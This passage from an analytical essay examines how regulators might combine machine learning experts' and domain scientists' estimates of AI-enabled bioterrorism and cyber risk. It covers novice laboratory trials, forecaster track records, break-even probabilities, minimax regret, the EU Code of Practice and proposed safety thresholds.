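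All of these trials used models from 2025. No known laboratory trial has tested novices with 2026 models, though Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* announces plans to repeat the work. After learning the first results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected a success rate with AI of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their original forecasts were too high, so they may have overcorrected. A repeat would be a good opportunity to ask machine learning experts for forecasts as well, before anyone sees the results.

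### Too little on tests, too much in the laboratory

Domain experts underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how well novices using AI would do in a laboratory. This is thin evidence that they generally underestimate machines and overestimate people. It comes from one trial and one benchmark whose result they forecast badly, and the two surveys may not have had the same respondents.

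Superforecasters showed the same pattern as domain scientists. They expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030 and to double the novices' success rate. They were among the worst groups on AI progress in Todd's scoring, but the best on the laboratory trial.

A general tendency to expect little change would explain both results. A forecaster with this tendency would be wrong when benchmark scores rise from 2% to 40% in a year and right when novices mostly fail. If this is what happened, the superforecasters' accuracy in the trial came from a sound habit, not special insight into laboratory work. The habit is useful for most questions, but it can't show whether an unlikely attack has a probability of 3% or 0.1%. Todd notes a similar contrast in the economy, where most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on growth or employment, even though many had underestimated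 the technology.

The two errors may also come from one belief, that an AI system able to answer a virologist's questions could turn a novice into something like a virologist. People who believe this would consider the test very difficult, expect AI to take years to pass it, and expect large effects once it had. In fact, AI passed early and the effects in the laboratory were small. This explanation fits the survey by Williams and colleagues, in which biosecurity experts' median estimate of the annual risk rose fivefold when they assumed that AI had passed the test.

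### Weights for each node

If these errors are typical, they partly cancel when an expert multiplies the nodes. Someone who underestimates the capability and overestimates the resulting harm can reach a reasonable annual probability by luck, and correcting only one error could then make the estimate worse. In the running example, taking the capability from the machine learning experts and the harm from the domain scientists gives 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.6% a year. If the harm figure were three times too high, the correct answer would be 0.2%, and the domain scientists' original estimate of 0.1% would have been closer than the combined one.

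An earlier scheme for the example gave each discipline 80% of the weight on its own node, which produced an estimate of 0.9% a year. The track records offer some support for giving machine learning experts that much weight on capability. They offer much less support for giving it to domain scientists on harm, because the virologists had the least accurate forecasts of how many novices would succeed. If an organiser keeps the 80% for machine learning on capability but weights the disciplines equally on harm, the pooled probability of the capability stays at 0.5, the pooled probability of harm given the capability rises from 0.018 to 0.03, and their product is 1.5%. The regulator's hypothetical limit is 1%, so the decision depends on whether domain scientists deserve extra weight on harm. Nobody has tested their accuracy on harm against that of machine learning experts.

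Giving the disciplines equal weight on harm is still a judgment that goes beyond the evidence, though. A poor forecast by virologists doesn't show that machine learning experts are good at judging attackers. Besides laboratory skill, the harm node covers whether anyone with the necessary means wants to cause the harm, whether they evade the authorities, and how well defences work. A biosecurity expert may know a great deal about these other factors despite being too optimistic about beginners. The trial excluded all these factors, along with obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

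An organiser could make better use of the results by splitting the harm node into a baseline and the change AI makes to it. The virologists' estimates of the novices' baseline were far too high, but their estimates of how much AI would change it were fairly close. In a risk model with separate values for attackers with and without AI, the modeller could take the novices' baseline from the trial and ask virologists only for the change. This is possible wherever a measurement exists, and it reduces the dispute about weights, because nobody needs to weight opinions about a number that someone has measured.

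### From novices to catastrophes

This assumes that people who forecast such intermediate results well are also better at estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3% among all the forecasters and 0.18% among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately. But the middle half of those 15 estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. Selecting the best forecasters of the trial therefore hardly narrows the answer, even though they had agreed fairly closely about the trial itself.

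Among the 65 forecasters who answered again three months later, learning the results lowered the median estimate of the risk only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They still considered such trials relevant, since their median rose to 0.7% when they imagined a new one in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. A fivefold effect in the laboratory thus roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. If they are right that laboratory results affect the risk this weakly, most of the uncertainty lies in parts of the problem that novice trials don't test.

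Questions about the trial also involved larger probabilities than the running example does. Their answers were between about 5% and 70%, a range in which a good forecaster has to avoid errors of tens of percentage points. The running example depends on the difference between 0.1% and 3%, and a person could be excellent at the trial questions without ever having had to distinguish such small probabilities.

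Organisers could test that skill directly by asking about many unlikely events instead of waiting for one, such as unusually large data breaches, rare infrastructure failures or outbreaks of uncommon diseases. If the domain scientists gave each of 78 independent events a 0.1% chance of happening in the coming year, the other discipline gave each a 3% chance, and none happened, the result would favour the domain scientists ten to one. It would be hard to find 78 independent events on which the disciplines differ that much. The events would also have to resemble AI-enabled attacks closely enough for the record to be relevant, and fewer events qualify as the required resemblance increases.

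## Whether a decision needs one number

A regulator has to decide whether to require a safeguard, whether the experts' estimates are combined or separate. One view is that this decision always implies a probability of harm, so a regulator who refuses to combine the estimates still weights them implicitly. The opposing view is that many decisions would be the same under every discipline's estimate, so the regulator often doesn't need to weight them.

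### When both estimates favour the same choice

The break-even probability is the probability of harm above which a safeguard is worth its cost. If an attack would cause a loss of $L$, and a safeguard that removes the risk costs $c$ a year, the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose the attack in the running example would cost $100 billion, an invented figure like the others. The expected loss is then $3 billion a year using the machine learning experts' estimate of 3%, and $0.1 billion a year using the domain scientists' 0.1%.

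| Annual cost of the safeguard | Break-even probability | Machine learning experts | Domain scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 billion | 0.05% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $0.5 billion | 0.5% | Adopt | Omit |
| $5 billion | 5% | Omit | Omit |

The disciplines' estimates lead to different decisions only if the safeguard costs between $0.1 billion and $3 billion a year. This assumes that a 1% chance of losing $100 billion is as bad as losing $1 billion for certain. Many people would consider the 1% chance worse, which lowers the break-even probability. But the $100 billion loss would have to count five times as heavily before the domain scientists' estimate justified spending $0.5 billion a year.

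Larger stakes leave more room for agreement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the expected harm from the increase in epidemic risk it models at 12,000 deaths, or about $100 billion, per year. Even if another group's estimate were thirty times lower, at about $3.3 billion a year, both groups would favour paying $0.5 billion to prevent the harm.

### What a choice reveals

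The statistician Leonard Savage gave the first view its theoretical basis. According to notes from cemmap, an econometrics research centre in London, the axioms that Savage published in 1954 imply that people should maximise expected utility using subjective probabilities. Someone whose choices satisfy the axioms therefore acts as if they had a probability in mind, even if they never state one.

A regulator who pays $0.5 billion for the safeguard acts as if the annual probability of an attack were at least 0.5%. If $w$ is the weight on the machine learning experts' estimate, this means that

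$$0.03w + 0.001(1-w) \ge 0.005, \qquad w \ge \frac{0.004}{0.029} \approx 14\%$$

The choice implies only that the weight $w$ is at least 14%. Two officials who would give the machine learning experts weights of 20% and 90% can agree on the safeguard without settling their difference. For the original panel, the linear and logarithmic pools, each calculated with equal weight per expert and with equal weight per discipline, give four figures between 0.55% and 2.3%, and the safeguard is also the better choice at all four.

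Lempert and colleagues distinguish between using probability to make a factual claim about the world and using it to summarise which beliefs would support which policy. The 14% is used in the second way, and nobody has to believe that it is the right weight. Lempert and colleagues also warn that decision makers tend to treat any probability distribution as a true guide to the future, which is a reason not to publish a pooled figure that the decision doesn't need.

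The first view is stronger when a regulator makes many decisions about the same risk. Suppose the regulator makes one developer spend $2 billion on a safeguard but excuses another from spending $0.2 billion on a safeguard that would reduce the risk by the same amount. Swapping the two decisions would save $1.8 billion without changing the risk, whichever discipline's estimate is right. Using one break-even probability for every case would avoid this waste. The regulator could adopt that probability as a policy without presenting it as the experts' shared estimate.

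### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without weights. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* presents it as a reasonable option for people who can't give credible subjective probabilities. The regret of an option is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best option, given that a particular account of the risk is right. For option $a$ and account $k$,

$$R(a,k) = C(a,k) - \min_b C(b,k)$$

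where $C$ is the total cost, including expected losses. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. For the $0.5 billion safeguard, wrongly omitting it costs 3 − 0.5 = $2.5 billion a year in expectation, and wrongly adopting it costs 0.5 − 0.1 = $0.4 billion.

| Option | Regret if the machine learning experts are right | Regret if the domain scientists are right | Largest regret |
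|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 0 | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Omit | $2.5 billion | 0 | $2.5 billion |

Under minimax regret, the regulator should therefore adopt the safeguard. The table also shows that once the safeguard is in place, learning which discipline is right can save at most $0.4 billion a year, so further research is worth no more than that.

The rule is less free of weights than it looks. With two accounts and two options, it recommends the safeguard whenever

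$$c - 0.1 < 3 - c, \qquad c < 1.55$$

with costs in billions of dollars. This is the same cut-off as the linear pool gives when each discipline has half the weight. The two methods can differ when more options are available. Suppose the regulator can apply the safeguard to a share $s$ of the AI system's users, at a proportional cost and with a proportional effect on the risk. The regrets are then $2.5(1-s)$ and $0.4s$, and the larger of them is smallest when $s$ is about 86%. A regulator who minimised expected cost would apply the safeguard to everyone or to no one, except at the exact weight where the two are equally good.

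Economists have used minimax regret where researchers couldn't agree on how to weight rival climate models. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, argue that equal weights lack a compelling foundation, and that a model that fits historical data won't necessarily predict well. They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, which determine how much future costs count today, to get 42 possible states of the world. They then compared 43 policies, the optimal one for each state plus one with no emissions cuts. The results supported a low discount rate of 2%, and warming stayed below 2°C for most of the cost and damage assumptions they tried.

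*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) also uses minimax regret, with average regret as an alternative. Minimising average regret is the same as minimising average cost, so this alternative gives every state equal weight.

### Objections to minimax regret

A critic would call minimax regret too cautious because it ignores how plausible each account is. Suppose the safeguard costs $1.5 billion, and the regulator has good reason to give the machine learning experts' estimate only 20% of the weight. The expected loss is then 0.2 × $3 billion + 0.8 × $0.1 billion = $0.68 billion a year. A regulator following minimax regret would still pay for the safeguard, even though it costs more than twice the expected loss.

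One extreme estimate can also change the rule's result. If the safeguard costs $2 billion, the largest regret is $1.9 billion for adopting it and $1 billion for omitting it, so the rule leads to omitting it. Suppose another expert joins the panel and puts the annual probability at 10%, which implies an expected loss of $10 billion. The largest regret for omitting the safeguard rises to $8 billion, so the rule now leads to adopting it, even if nobody else finds the newcomer's estimate credible.

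Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose a partial remedy. The decision maker gives each account a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, rather than treating it as either possible or impossible, and multiplies its regrets by that number. If the two original accounts have a degree of 1, the newcomer's account reverses the recommendation only if its degree is above 1.9/8, or about 0.24. Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to 1, so the regulator can lower one without raising the others. But someone still has to choose them, and a dispute over whether an account should get 0.2 or 0.3 would look much like a dispute over weights.

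In 1951 Savage criticized the older minimax rule, which considers only the worst outcome of each option, as "ultra-pessimistic". He denied that this criticism applied to minimax regret. In the running example, a decision-maker following the older rule would pay up to $3 billion for the safeguard, while one following minimax regret would pay up to $1.55 billion, because minimax regret also counts wasted money as a regret.

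Herman Chernoff raised a different objection in 1954, that adding an option can change the choice between the others even if nobody chooses the new one. Suppose the safeguard costs $1.5 billion, and a developer proposes a wider release without it. The wider release would double the risk and bring $1 billion a year in benefits.

| Option | Largest regret before the proposal | Largest regret after the proposal |
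|---|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguard | $1.4 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Omit the safeguard | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Release more widely | – | $3.5 billion |

The rule rejects the wider release but now also recommends omitting the safeguard. A developer could exploit this by proposing a release it never expected to be allowed. Dominitz and Manski don't consider consistency across hypothetical choices a virtue in itself and care more about how well a rule works for actual decisions. That defence is weaker if the people the regulator oversees can choose the options. The tactic would not work against the $0.5 billion safeguard, because adopting it would still have the smallest regret.

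### A fixed limit of 1% a year

Unlike a comparison of costs and benefits, a limit on risk doesn't depend on what the safeguard costs. If the limit is 1% a year, the choice of pooling rule can decide the outcome, because only one of the four pooled figures is below it: the 0.55% from the logarithmic pool with equal weight per discipline.

A regulator who used the 0.55% estimate would allow the release without a safeguard. Yet by that estimate, the $0.5 billion safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $0.55 billion a year. A safeguard can therefore be worthwhile even when the risk is already within the limit. A limit can also require a safeguard that costs more than the loss it prevents, which may be justified if the people at risk receive few of the system's benefits.

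The regulator could also require each discipline's estimate to be within the limit, instead of applying the limit to a pooled figure. The developer would then need a safeguard that removes at least two thirds of the risk, which would bring the machine learning experts' 3% down to 1%. The domain scientists would consider the safeguard unnecessary, but both disciplines would agree that the system met the limit. The drawback is that the group with the highest estimate would always determine whether a system passes.

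The regulator could also set a separate rule for disagreement. It could allow the release if both estimates are below the limit, block it if both are above, and require a limited release with further testing if only one is above.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to manage systemic risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice as a voluntary way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

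The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits developers who sign the Code to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, in numbers, words or a mixture. One of its examples is a table that gives both probability and damage as ranges, so a developer could enter "0.1–3%" without pooling experts' estimates.

The release decision is still yes or no. Developers must describe and justify in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, normally with tiers based on a model's capabilities, which may also include risk estimates. They then apply these criteria with a safety margin for uncertainty and proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

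The Code mentions expert panels as a possible source of information, but it has no rule for combining experts who disagree. It calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling and estimating risk but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define the term. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) doesn't list the subject among the topics that signatories and the EU's AI Office discussed that July.

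The safety margin could settle some cases anyway. If a developer halved the limit in the running example to 0.5% to allow for uncertainty, all four pooled figures would exceed it. But the Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, and a developer who reduced the limit by a quarter, to 0.75%, could still use the 0.55% figure to justify a release.

### What "Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds" proposes

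Anterola and colleagues want AI companies to share minimum thresholds that outsiders can check. For cyber and biological misuse, their common measure is expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success.

Their lowest cyber threshold does not use expert opinion. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model's success rate on the simulated 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the rate is above zero. The number of attempts and the computing budget would be fixed in advance. A single success is enough to trigger the threshold, so the chance of triggering it depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would trigger it about 18% of the time with ten attempts and 87% of the time with a hundred.

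Their conclusion about the harm from public access to such a model doesn't need one number. Their central estimate is about $68 billion a year in additional harm, which scales with an estimate of global cybercrime damage that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the low end, the result is well above their reference point of $1 billion. Whether access for vetted users only would be acceptable depends much more on the assumptions, most of which are the researchers' own.

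For biology, Anterola and colleagues only describe what a threshold should look like, because the expert estimates it would need don't exist yet. AI would cross the threshold if, at the 90th percentile of simulated results, it multiplied attackers' chance of success by more than a factor fixed in advance, such as two. The increase would also have to come mainly from the stages where practical barriers now stop attackers. Anterola and colleagues want a structured way to draw out disagreement among experts, but they don't say how to combine the answers if the experts are divided.

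Using a high percentile makes the weights less important, but the pooling rule still matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the machine learning experts think AI multiplies the chance of success by 3, while the domain scientists put the factor at 1.2. If each run of the simulation uses one expert's estimates, the 90th percentile is 3 as long as the machine learning experts supply more than 10% of the runs. If the modeller instead takes the geometric mean of the two disciplines' factors, the result is 1.9 and the 10% threshold doesn't apply.

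### Fixing the rule in advance

The regulator can define the harm and set the makeup of the panel, the pooling rule, the weights and the limit before anyone sees the estimates, so that no one can steer the result afterward. It can also decide in advance what happens if some disciplines' estimates are above the limit and others' are below it.

Advance commitments mattered in April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. OpenAI had already published a cyber threshold, so when GPT-5.5 reached it, the company added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated attack but triggered no protocol under Anthropic's scaling policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still take precautions, but outsiders had no prior commitment to judge them against.

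The EU Code provides only part of this protection. A developer must confirm its risk framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, but the deadline doesn't prevent it from seeing an expert panel's estimates first. It can also revise the framework later if it records and explains the changes.

A pooling rule can favour one side even when it is chosen before the experts give their estimates. If all the estimates are below 50%, the logarithmic pool never gives a higher result than the linear pool with the same weights. A developer who wants a low figure therefore knows to propose the logarithmic pool before asking any experts. The regulator should choose the limit and the pooling rule together, because a 1% limit is stricter with the linear pool.

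The rule also has to cover near misses. In an Anthropic trial, Claude Opus 4.5 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.97, just short of a threshold of 2 set in advance. Anterola and colleagues note that the sample was small and the published result had no confidence interval, so chance could have put the result on either side of the threshold. If a problem is found later, such as a question that several experts misread, the organiser can publish both the result under the original rule and the corrected one.

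### Safeguards that both disciplines favour

If the disciplines agree on what share of the risk each safeguard removes, they will also rank safeguards in the same order by risk reduction per dollar. A safeguard that removes a share $e$ of the risk prevents an expected loss of $epL$, where $p$ is the probability and $L$ is the loss. Both $p$ and $L$ are the same for every safeguard, so they cancel in a comparison of any two.

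| Safeguard | Risk removed | Annual cost | Net benefit at 3% | Net benefit at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | $0.04 billion | $1.46 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Thorough | 90% | $0.4 billion | $2.3 billion | −$0.31 billion |

Both disciplines estimate that the basic safeguard reduces more risk per dollar, and both prefer it to doing nothing, so the regulator can require it immediately. They still disagree about whether to spend another $0.36 billion to remove a further 40% of the original risk, a reduction worth $1.2 billion by one estimate and $0.04 billion by the other.

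The disciplines may not agree on the share of risk each safeguard removes, however, because a safeguard's effect depends on what holds attackers back. Preventing an AI model from giving dangerous information removes much of the risk if attackers mainly lack knowledge, but little if they mainly lack practical skill. Two disciplines can therefore rank safeguards in opposite orders even if they give the same overall probability. Organisers need to ask each discipline about the effect of each safeguard as well as the level of risk.

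A regulator can also combine safeguards that work at different points. The biosecurity experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected that protecting models against jailbreaks and screening orders for synthetic genetic material would greatly reduce risk. Jailbreak protection limits what attackers can learn from a model, and screening limits what they can obtain, so the combination doesn't depend entirely on one explanation of what stops them. Machine learning experts have not yet estimated the effect of this combination.
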